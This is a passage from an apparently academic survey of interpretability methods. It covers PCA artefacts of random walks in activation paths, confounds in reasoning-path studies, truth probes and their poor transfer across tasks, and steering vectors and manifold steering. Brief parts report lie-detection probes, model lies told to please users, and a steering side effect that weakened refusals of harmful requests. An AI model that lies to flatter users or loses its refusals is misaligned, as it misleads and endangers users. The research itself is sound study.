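A path through a model's layers has a similar form, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) calculated what PCA does to a high-dimensional random walk. They wanted to understand plots of a network's parameters during training, but the result holds for any such walk.

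In a space with many dimensions, independent random steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras's theorem, two points that are m steps apart on the walk are therefore about √m step lengths apart, wherever the steps happened to go. A PCA plot depends only on the distances between points, so all long walks give nearly the same plot. After t of n steps, the position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and that component explains a share of the variance close to

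6/(π²k²)

This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first component moves steadily from one end to the other, while the second goes out and comes back. Plotted against each other, they form a parabolic arch because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched the formula closely.

Even in a random walk of only six points, as many as there are continuous thoughts in many Coconut and CODI models, the first two principal components explain 64% and 17% of the variance. A small number of components also doesn't show that a path is simple. Twelve components explain 95% of the variance of a long random walk, although every step goes in a new direction.

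The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* warns about this mistake in the study of layers. It describes similar curves that had been interpreted as two behaviours, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. The first two principal components of a random walk have the same two shapes.

Smoothness can produce waves even without a random walk. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain Shinn's finding that PCA produces oscillating components from smooth signals and from signals shifted in time. If many paths make the same brief movement at different moments, the components can oscillate even though no single path does. Averaging activations over neighbouring tokens makes a path smoother, so it could also produce oscillating components.

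But an arch may still reflect a real change. One commenter on the LessWrong post argues, with only a partial proof, that if a process develops in stages, PCA tends to put the turning point of the second component near the middle of that development. Another suggests comparing the result with shuffled data, which works only if the shuffling keeps the path smooth. Shuffling whole points doesn't change the PCA result, because PCA doesn't depend on their order. Shuffling each coordinate separately destroys the smoothness, so even a random walk would seem to have significant structure. A better test flips the sign of each step between points at random and adds the steps up again.

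### Reversals from unrelated points

For the other null model, suppose that three successive states x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent draws from the same cloud of points, with an average squared distance V from its centre. The two steps are a = x₂ − x₁ and b = x₃ − x₂. On average,

a·b = −V and ‖a‖² = ‖b‖² = 2V

In many dimensions these quantities stay close to their averages, so the cosine between the steps is about −V/2V = −0.5. The path seems to turn by 120° at every point, although no state has any influence on the next. This happens because x₂ appears with a plus sign in the first step and a minus sign in the second. (On a single axis the average cosine is −1/3, so the figure of −0.5 needs noise that spreads over many dimensions.)

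Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a process that connects the two null models:

x(t) = (1 − α)·x(t−1) + noise

With α = 0 the process is a random walk, and with α = 1 the states are independent. Once the process has run for a while, the average cosine between successive steps is about −α/2, so it falls from 0 to −0.5 as α rises from 0 to 1. The state tends to jump from one side of the centre to the other only if α is above 1, which takes the cosine below −0.5. Duraipandian and colleagues interpret negative cosines between continuous thoughts as reversals, but a cosine between −0.5 and 0 isn't enough to show a reversal.

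This process can also appear to settle. If it starts at the centre of a high-dimensional space, it moves outwards and then stays at a roughly constant distance from the centre, which is 2.3 times the size of the random step for α = 0.1. A plot of the distance from the start would level off even though the state never stops moving.

### Is there a universal signature?

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded the final-layer activation at every token while Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B wrote solutions in four domains. He reports that alignment, the average cosine between a solution's net displacement and the mean displacement of all solutions, hardly changes across domains and model sizes. The global dimension is the number of principal components that explain 95% of the variance across problems, and the local dimension is the number that explain 95% within a single solution.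 The table lists the 8B model first.

| Domain | Problems | Global dimension | Global ÷ local dimension | Change in alignment | Cosine between steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 5,000 | 501 → 274 | 9.82 → 0.98 | +0.22 | −0.40 → −0.40 |
| Science | 500 | 237 → 235 | 4.65 → 1.03 | +0.15 | −0.40 → −0.40 |
| Code | 164 | 115 → 92 | 1.12 → 1.10 | +0.18 | −0.42 → −0.40 |
| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 → 501 | 9.82 → 9.82 | −0.01 | −0.42 → −0.40 |

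Anderson concludes that legal reasoning "crystallises" in the larger model, while science and mathematics stay "liquid" and code forms a "lattice" of separate clusters. He calls the cosine of −0.4 a universal feature of transformer reasoning and attributes it to attention and the feedforward network pulling in opposite directions.

Anderson compares −0.4 with 0, the value for a random walk, but it is unremarkable compared with −0.5. The formula −α/2 gives −0.4 if neighbouring activations have a correlation of only 0.2. A correlation that low would be unsurprising in the final layer, where activations mainly serve to predict the next token and neighbouring tokens are usually different words. The measurement also can't show whether attention and the feedforward network oppose each other, because it uses only one state per token, recorded after both have run in every layer.

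The reported dimensions may also reflect software limits. The global dimension is exactly 501 in three of the eight conditions, which suggests that the software stopped at 500 components. If so, the result for mathematics means "more than 500" at both sizes, and the measurement may have missed a change. Dividing the global dimension by the ratio gives a local dimension of 51 in four conditions and about 84 to 280 in the other four, as if a limit of 50 components had applied to only some of them. For law, the local dimension rises more than fivefold, which accounts for most of the tenfold drop in the ratio that Anderson calls "untangling".

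Anderson also measured the global dimension at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the 45% fall for law reflects how the models represent the questions. The 164 code problems can span at most 163 dimensions, so code was bound to look more compact than law. The higher alignment could also have a trivial cause. Every path starts at the end of the prompt, and solutions that finish within the 512-token limit probably end in similar ways, so a model that finishes more often would have better aligned paths.

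Anderson also trained a network to predict a solution's last activation from the start of its path. A decoder trained on these predictions answered 63.6% of legal classification questions correctly, ten percentage points above the baselines. He ran this test only on the 8B model, in which legal reasoning had supposedly not yet crystallised, so it doesn't show that crystallisation makes reasoning more predictable. Anderson acknowledges that the datasets differ in size, difficulty and answer format, and that he tested only one model family at two sizes. His results give no good reason to expect a universal signature of reasoning.

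### Seven confounds and their controls

Even a pattern that neither null model can produce may come from something other than reasoning.

| Confound | How it can create a pattern | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem difficulty | Models solve more of the easy problems, whose paths may differ anyway | Generate several solutions per problem and compare right and wrong ones within each problem |
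| Answer length | Longer solutions have longer paths and less net movement per token | Match lengths, and test how well length alone predicts |
| Step number | Each step has its own average activation | Subtract that average, and compare only steps with the same number |
| Repeated words | Activations reflect words such as "wait" or the letter of an option | Train a classifier on the words alone and give it the same test |
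| Prompt format | Templates and answer markers fix where paths begin and end | Test on a format that played no part in the fitting |
| Activation norm | Larger activations take longer steps and have lower curvature | Rescale the activations, and test how well the norm alone predicts |
| Choosing the best layer afterwards | One of many layers will look good by chance | Choose the layer on separate problems, or repeat the whole search with shuffled labels |

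Problem difficulty can create a large difference in average path length between right and wrong solutions, even when they don't differ at any given difficulty. Suppose every easy problem produces a path of length 10 and every hard one a path of length 20, whether or not the model solves it. If the model solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 30 of 100 hard ones, the average length is 12.5 for right solutions and 18.75 for wrong ones.

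Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC can also make a useless measure look informative. With 67 right and 67 wrong solutions, the AUROC of a useless measure varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest AUROC among 32 independent layers would then average about 0.60. Real layers resemble each other, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

Duraipandian and colleagues' PCA plots illustrate the problem with step number. In both Coconut and CODI, the clearest division is between early and late thoughts, while the average paths for right and wrong answers nearly overlap. They acknowledge that the main directions reflect the phase of the computation rather than its success.

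To control for wording, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on short word sequences from one dataset, tests it on another, and uses its accuracy as a baseline for probes that make the same transfer. The paper applies this to the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found in Llama 2. When the classifier is trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller, the baseline is 0%, because the same pair of numbers now has the opposite answer. The published probe scored 7% on this transfer with the 13-billion-parameter model, so it mostly followed the wording. With the 70-billion-parameter model it scored 55%, which is barely better than chance but far above the baseline.

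High scores need the same scrutiny. *Rift* (2026) tests a probe for detecting lies in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The researchers collected honest and false answers to 12 questions each in geography, science and history, then trained the probe on one subject and tested it on the others. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations of training and test subject. In a test across layers, the AUROC never fell below 0.965, even in the earliest layers. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers, and they leave a test with a different format to later work.

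### Truth looks different from task to task

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that a direction that tracks correctness on one task usually doesn't work on others, which suggests that models don't represent correctness in one general way. Linear probes for different tasks pointed in different directions and relied on almost entirely different coordinates, and only probes with similar directions transferred. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compares directions for science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions in five models. No two directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most of the cosines were within 0.17 of zero.

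Two probes can have a small cosine but still give similar scores. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.95 because both depend mostly on the first axis. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a cosine that takes the spread of the activations into account predicts transfer between tasks almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

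A direction learned on one task sometimes means the opposite on another. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of made-up answers. Chance is 0.5, and reversing the probe that scored 0.18 would give 0.82. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations contained the information, but the directions learned on TruthfulQA were the wrong ones for reading it.

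Researchers disagree about whether training on several tasks at once solves this. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that a larger mixture of tasks doesn't help. *The Confidence Manifold* reports gains of 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-trained models but at most 5.2 in GPT-2 models, so the answer may depend on the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also finds that joint training works, including on lies told to please the user, where probes trained on other kinds of lie had failed. It concludes that general and task-specific directions coexist. But a probe that succeeds on the tasks in its training mixture may still fail on a new one. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which even paraphrases and typing errors affected probes.

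Damirchi and colleagues, drawing on Zhou and colleagues' work, tested speed and curvature and found that they performed inconsistently. This is the closest thing to a failed replication for measures of movement, though it isn't a strict replication because Zhou and colleagues hadn't tested for correctness. It shows that a pattern found in carefully constructed texts may be of little use elsewhere.

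### Predicting the path from behaviour

Most of these problems arise because researchers look for a pattern first and explain it afterwards. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) instead worked out from a model's choices how its beliefs should develop before looking at its activations.

In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The correct belief can be calculated at every point. Each button starts with a 25% probability of being the biased one. If button A shows red once, its probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%, and a second red raises it to 52%.

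Real players don't update perfectly, so Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model of behaviour to their choices. One of its parameters, β, describes memory. At round t, the evidence from round u has the weight

exp(−β(t − u)) if β > 0; 1 if β = 0; exp(β(u − 1)) if β < 0

A positive β means the player gives early evidence less weight than later evidence, and a negative β means the player gives it more. Another parameter describes how closely the final choice follows the player's belief. For gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, β was close to zero at high reasoning effort and negative at low effort.

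This leads to a testable prediction for one game, in which the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. At high effort the activations should move from the region for C to the region for A, and at low effort they should stay near C. Guiomar and colleagues averaged the activations for each choice and checked which average each round's activations were closest to. At high effort, the path left C at round 12, passed B and stayed near A from round 14. At low effort it remained near C throughout. A random walk might also drift from C to A, but nothing would link that drift to the change in evidence or to high effort.

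The design is stronger than the evidence so far. The detailed comparison covers only one game. The researchers fitted the behavioural model to the choices and also grouped the activations by choice, so activations that encode only the current choice could produce the same match. The activations came from layer 1 of 24, averaged over the last five tokens of the written reasoning in each round, and those tokens may simply name the button. Across 50 games at each effort level, linear probes predicted the choice with an R² above 0.8 at the level they were trained on, but near zero at the other. Guiomar and colleagues call their results correlational. A fuller test would cover every game in which the leading button changes and leave out tokens that name a button.

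### From correlation to cause

The steps below start with the tests that need the fewest resources. The first five can establish only a correlation, and the last three test for a cause.

1. Choose the layer, token position and measure on one set of problems, write down the expected result, and keep a separate set for the test.
2. Run the complete analysis on a random walk and on unrelated points, with the same number of states, dimensions and step sizes as the real paths.
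3. Compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem, at the same step and of similar length.
4. Check that the path predicts better than wording, length, activation norm and a probe on the final state, both separately and together.
5. Apply the measure without refitting to a new prompt format, a new task and another model, and report scores below chance as well as above it.
6. Replace the states with states from another problem, and check whether the answer changes to the one that the new states imply.
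7. Change only the property in question, such as the speed or a single direction, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere.
8. Predict the size and direction of the effect in advance, and repeat the test on new problems while checking that the model still writes normally.

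## Steering with a fixed direction and predicting when it will fail

Adding the same vector to a model's activations, whatever the question, takes less compute than other ways of intervening on them. It often changes the model's behaviour as intended, and researchers can partly predict when it won't.

### Building a steering vector

The standard method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model reads the question twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. Braun records the activation at the answer each time and averages the differences over n questions:

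s = (1/n) · Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, and a⁻ is the activation for the other answer. Subtracting the mean of all a⁻ from the mean of all a⁺ gives the same vector s, so researchers also call it the difference of means. During generation, they add λs to the activation, where λ is the strength.

Researchers also have to choose a layer and which token positions to change. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes adding a vector at layer 40 for every token, which leaves half the network to process the change. The researchers built the vector from half of their 100 prompts and tested it on the rest. They ran the model with the steering strength set to zero to catch differences caused by the software alone.

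A test of steering should measure both the intended effect and any damage to the output. For multiple-choice questions, the effect is how much steering changes the gap between the two answers' scores. To detect damage, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, and tracks its length. At high strength, one method for making answers more compassionate lengthened them from about 360 to 1,000 tokens.

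### An average that misleads

Suppose the first coordinate of a two-number activation measures how far the model leans towards "Yes". In three of four training questions, "Yes" is the answer that shows the behaviour, and in the fourth it is "No". The four differences are

(3, 1), (3, −1), (2, 0) and (−4, 0)

and their mean is (1, 0). Adding this vector helps on the first three questions. On the fourth, it pushes the model towards "Yes", which is the wrong way, and a greater strength only makes this worse.

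The differences also partly cancel. Their average length is about 3.1, but the steering vector has a length of only 1. The steering vector has a cosine of at least 0.95 with each of the first three differences and −1 with the fourth.

Balancing the "Yes" and "No" answers in the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. Braun cites work by Tan and colleagues, who found that models' preferences for particular answer tokens still explained part of the variation between questions.

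### How often steering goes the wrong way

Braun tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets, each with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, its political and ethical attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each dataset, Braun built a vector at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others at a strength of 1. The study compared seven kinds of training prompt, which varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction and five worked examples.

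On average, every kind of prompt moved the answers in the intended direction, but the answers to 29% to 43% of questions moved the other way, depending on the prompt. Across datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. It was between 9.5% and 22.5% for the six datasets that were easiest to steer, and around half for the six hardest.

Better prompts didn't make steering more reliable. Different prompts produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets. Braun concludes that the problem lies in how the model represents a behaviour. But within a dataset, the results for individual questions agreed much less, and some kinds of prompt even produced opposite patterns, so which questions go wrong depends partly on the vector.

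### Two geometric predictors

Braun tested two explanations that can be checked before any steering. One is that the differences between example pairs are inconsistent. The measure is the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. The other is that the two classes of activation overlap. To test this, Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two class means and computed

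d′ = (distance between the means) / √(average of the two variances)

Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the effect, the share of questions that moved the wrong way, and the overall ranking of the datasets.

Even in the best datasets, the differences were far from perfectly consistent. They were typically about twice as long as the steering vector, compared with more than four times as long in the worst datasets. If all differences in a dataset have similar lengths, as Braun found, their average cosine with the steering vector is roughly 1 divided by this ratio, which is about 0.5 (an angle of 60°) for the best datasets and less than 0.25 for the worst.

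Part of the correlation with effect size arises because Braun didn't rescale the vectors to a common length, so a dataset with inconsistent differences got a shorter vector, which steered more weakly. The correlation with questions steered the wrong way is better evidence, because weaker steering in the same direction should not normally reverse the effect.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the tests to six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets. They measured success as the change in the score gap per unit of steering strength. Their best predictor of success was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two classes. They also created artificial activations with a known behaviour direction and checked how well the difference of means recovered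 that direction.

| Measure | Correlation with steering success, six models | Correlation with recovery of the known direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Average cosine between differences and vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity (how few random dimensions can separate the classes) | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension of the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

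Across all models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with success at 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. Controlling for the dataset or the layer barely changed the correlation. The simple measures therefore predict success better than the more complex geometric ones, at least for multiple-choice answers.

### Does failure mean that the behaviour isn't linear?

Braun concludes that a constant shift is too simple for many behaviours, because the model doesn't represent them along a single direction. The evidence fits this, but it would also fit a single direction plus variation that doesn't affect the behaviour. Suppose the differences for two questions are (1, 5) and (1, −5). Each has a cosine of only 0.2 with their mean, (1, 0). If the behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, steering with the mean still works on both questions.

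Overlapping classes can mislead in a similar way. If one question takes the activation from 0 to 2 and another takes it from 3 to 5, the classes overlap along the line, but adding 2 works perfectly for both. The same problem appears more generally in Bhattarai and Alhanai's experiment with artificial activations, where the difference of means sometimes recovered the behaviour's direction poorly even though the behaviour was linear by construction.

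Braun also used two standard classifiers to look for better directions, and these separated the classes with little or no overlap even in a dataset that was hard to steer. This separation is weak evidence about the model, because Braun plotted the same activations used to train the classifiers, and a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

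Collecting more examples of the same kind would probably not help much, because in most datasets a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Braun acknowledges that the findings are correlational and that a common cause could explain both poor geometry and poor steering.

### Strength, context and side effects

A steering vector can also fail because it is applied at the wrong strength. Different prompts might need different strengths, but Braun found no sign that this was the main problem. The differences between activations for the two answers varied in length by a similar proportion in datasets that were easy and hard to steer. This evidence is only indirect, because the distance between those activations isn't necessarily the strength needed to switch answers. Some newer methods set the strength separately for each activation, based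 on the basin it lies in.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of increasing the steering strength. For each prompt, they took one answer that shows the target behaviour and a matching one that shows its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures preference, and the sum measures utility, meaning how likely the model is to give a sensible answer of either kind. In a Gemma and a Qwen model, the logarithm of the ratio first rose linearly with strength and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction.

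Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to off-manifold activations. They assume that later layers process an activation less reliably the farther it is from the manifold, and they derive curves that fit the measurements closely. But they didn't measure the distance to the manifold, so the fit doesn't establish the cause.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) tests this more directly. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on natural activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards the manifold. This improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the intended concept in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper also reports that a steering vector often has to be at least about as long as the activation itself. Adding a vector that large probably produces an activation unlike those the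 later layers normally receive.

Steering with a fixed direction may also fail because the right direction depends on the context. For example, a probe trained on one part of Sarfati and colleagues' curves became less accurate farther along. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small changes to a model's attention matrices, which shift activations differently in different contexts. The average shift was close to the difference of means for some concepts but not others. On AxBench, a test of steering towards particular concepts, the method scored 1.55 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.32 for the best reference method, a written prompt. Because the reference was a prompt, the comparison doesn't show that a changing direction beats a fixed one. Jafari and colleagues also note that a low cosine with the difference of means doesn't rule out some other fixed direction.

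Steering can also fail when features are entangled, because the vector changes something besides its target. Braun cites work by Zou and colleagues in which steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that crowding, meaning how closely other features' directions resemble a feature's own, helps predict how easily researchers can steer that feature. How often features were active together was not a reliable predictor, mainly because 59 of the 75 features tested were never active in the small set of reference prompts.

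### From reasoning prompts to sparse features

The same method can make a model reason in writing. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked two models roughly 300 questions, once telling them to think step by step and once telling them to answer immediately. They averaged the activations over all tokens for each instruction and subtracted one mean from the other to get a steering vector. Llama 3 8B averaged 71.5% on four benchmarks with the vector added, compared with 69.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Mistral 7B averaged about 51% and 50%, respectively.

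These vectors could easily contain more than reasoning, because the two instructions also lead to different formats and lengths, and the average includes these differences. As a remedy, *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) used only the beginning of each response and cut the slow-thinking example to about the same length as the fast one. This also kept signals for the end of the reasoning out of the vector.

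Another remedy is to split the activation into parts, which He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did with sparse autoencoders in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (first released in January 2026 as *A Latent Computational Mode*). They found the features that differed most between step-by-step and direct prompts on 1,000 GSM8K training problems, then kept those that had the desired effect when activated. They then told the model to answer directly but activated the chosen features at the first generated token. They used one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen model and ten in each Gemma model.

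The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 24.5% (17) | 34.5% (32) | 8.4% (6) |
| Difference of means | 68.4% (88) | 34.6% (32) | 16.2% (46) |
| Sparse features | 73.3% (83) | 60.0% (141) | 74.0% (243) |
| Step-by-step prompt | 79.3% (234) | 61.1% (421) | 78.1% (193) |

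The researchers argue that the difference of means does worse because it mixes reasoning with format and verbosity. The difference of means failed to trigger written reasoning in Qwen, but it worked in Llama and came within five points of the sparse feature. The comparison also favours the sparse features, because the researchers selected them for their effect on training problems but tuned only the strength of the difference of means.

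Sparse steering still uses a fixed direction but chooses it more carefully. Activating a previously inactive feature mainly adds that feature's output vector, which is the same for every problem.

### Longer answers or better reasoning?

In all three models, accuracy rose only when the answers became longer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first token changed from a number or a dollar sign to "Let", as in "Let's". A model that writes out a solution can use the written steps, so the gain doesn't show that its hidden reasoning improved.

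Two of the controls suggest that the feature reflects more than format or length. Prompting the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore", but without calculating anything, activated the feature even less than asking for a direct answer. Suppressing 25 of the features in Qwen3 4B while it reasoned step by step cut GSM8K accuracy from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses got slightly longer, so length alone is not enough for a correct answer. Suppressing 25 unrelated features at the same strength would help show whether the damage is specific to reasoning.

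He and colleagues describe the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, but it doesn't indicate whether the reasoning is good. On 200 problems, its activation had a correlation of −0.02 with correctness when the model was given step-by-step prompts. Its correlation with the type of prompt was also weak, at 0.14.

A limit on response length may have distorted some of the comparisons. On GPQA, a four-option science test, the step-by-step responses of the two Qwen models averaged 508 and 510 tokens with little variation, which suggests that they were cut off at 512. Their scores were below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote more than 3,500 tokens on average, and its score rose from 34.3% to 42.9% with a step-by-step prompt and to 41.4% with steering. These gains cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that GPQA depends little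 on multi-step reasoning. A cutoff may also have lowered Qwen's step-by-step score on GSM8K and made steering look better by comparison.

Steering can change the length of a model's reasoning without making it more accurate. Sun and colleagues steered activations towards or away from the region where solutions end. Weak steering changed the length of the reasoning but moved accuracy by only about one percentage point, and at high strength the extra text was repetition. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering towards confidence shortened responses by 8.4% to 20.0%, with a slight loss of accuracy. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered some of the lost accuracy.

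The best length also depends on the problem. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length has little effect on accuracy for questions that are easy for a model or that it can't solve at all. For questions it sometimes solves, accuracy peaks near or slightly below the average length of its correct solutions. An average gain in accuracy could therefore come from better length control alone.

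To show that a vector improves reasoning, researchers should compare steered and unsteered solutions of equal length, and count the answers steering corrects and those it makes wrong. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) comes closer to this than most work. On PrOntoQA, steering added about two steps to solutions that were already correct and removed almost ten from those that had been incorrect. Steering could have produced that result by cutting off unproductive loops, but not by making the model write more.

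*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering can directly improve reasoning. The researchers trained a three-million-parameter model on a game that combines six numbers to reach a target. From 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the model can reach 425 by computing 10 × 50 − 75. If a move puts the target out of reach, the model has to go back. The researchers can calculate after each move whether the target is still reachable, so they know whether the reasoning is on track.

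Linear probes could predict early on whether the final answer would be right, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. But steering along directions for correctness did not help. In a test on 256 problems, a difference-of-means vector corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four correct ones. A vector optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected five and spoiled three, while a probe's direction corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering more often usually spoiled more answers.

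This is to be expected because a fixed vector is the same for every problem, so it can't contain the missing step of any particular one. It can make the model act as if it were on the right track, but it can't supply the numbers to multiply. The model in this experiment is tiny, but the argument doesn't depend on size.

### When a fixed direction is enough

A fixed vector can still trigger behavior that the model is already capable of. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding or subtracting such vectors raised or lowered how often two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning backtracked, expressed uncertainty and tested examples. The effects appeared on 50 tasks that the researchers hadn't used to build the vectors. One direction may be enough to control how a model approaches a problem.

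The method also takes very little compute. Building a vector requires a few hundred pairs of forward passes and no training, and for Llama 2 7B the vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. Xu and colleagues point out that adding it is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. Developers could therefore build it into the model with almost no extra computation. They can also compare it with other vectors, reverse it or switch it off, which is harder with a trained network that computes a new shift for every context.

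A developer can reject many bad vectors before using them by computing the average cosine and the signal-to-noise ratio from the activations that went into each vector. No threshold is universal, and the cosines of about 0.5 and 0.25 implied by Braun's data apply to one model answering multiple-choice questions. A vector that looks promising still needs to be tested on new prompts, with a separate count of the cases where it steers the model the wrong way, because a good average can hide them. Correcting a particular hidden step requires an intervention that depends on the problem, as some edits to continuous thoughts do.

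## Steering along curved surfaces and between basins

A fixed steering vector moves activations in a straight line, which is a problem if the model stores a concept along a curve, because the line leaves the curve. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 0.22 from the centre and 0.81 from the nearest weekday, almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other (0.87). The arc from Tuesday to Friday passes through Wednesday and Thursday.

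Some researchers therefore steer along fitted curves. Others look for the basins around natural activations and choose how far to push an activation so that it lands inside one.

### Following the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, tested steering along curved paths. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", including ones about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question in layer 28 of 32, where the model should have almost finished computing its answer.

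The activation manifold is fitted by reducing the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaging those for questions with the same answer, and drawing a smooth curve through the averages. The curve is a loop for weekdays and months and is open for letters and ages.

They fitted another curve to the model's output. For each answer, they averaged the probability the model gave to each possible answer, with one extra entry for all other tokens. They took the square roots of these averages and drew a curve through the resulting points. The straight-line distance between two of these points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The model tends to put its leftover probability on neighbouring days, so the output curve for weekdays is also a loop.

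Distances along the two curves correlated closely, from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays.

For steering, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a start and an end, placed 50 points along the path between them and replaced the model's activation with each point in turn. On the curved path, probability moved from day to day in order. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. To score how unnatural an output distribution p is, they found the closest distribution q on the output curve and computed

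−log Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ)

If q assigns probability 1 to Tuesday and p splits its probability evenly between Tuesday and Friday, the score is −log √0.5, or about 0.35. A path's total score is the sum of the scores along it.

They also worked in the opposite direction. They chose a path along the output curve and, starting from the straight line, searched for activations that would produce it. The last two columns of the table show how closely the straight line and the recovered path follow the activation curve, where an R² of 1 is a perfect match.

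| Task | Unnaturalness, straight path | Unnaturalness, curved path | R², straight line | R², recovered path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The recovered paths are good evidence that the curve matters, because the search aimed only at the outputs, apart from a small penalty used for months, letters and ages but not needed for weekdays. The penalty kept the length of each activation close to what the endpoints would suggest, which may itself favour a curved path.

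The steering comparison is less well controlled. The researchers replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but on the curved path they replaced only the 64 PCA components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the difference in naturalness may come from leaving more of the activation intact.

The method also worked on two-dimensional surfaces. The model processed a long random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of unrelated words and learned which words were neighbours. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the row and hardly affected the column. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along the straight path produced blurred cars, while steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.

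In all the language tasks, the researchers knew how the possible answers relate to each other, and they changed the answer itself. Wurgaft and colleagues write that the most interesting uses would change the intermediate quantities that lead to an answer, which they leave to future work.

### Does anything lie between the days?

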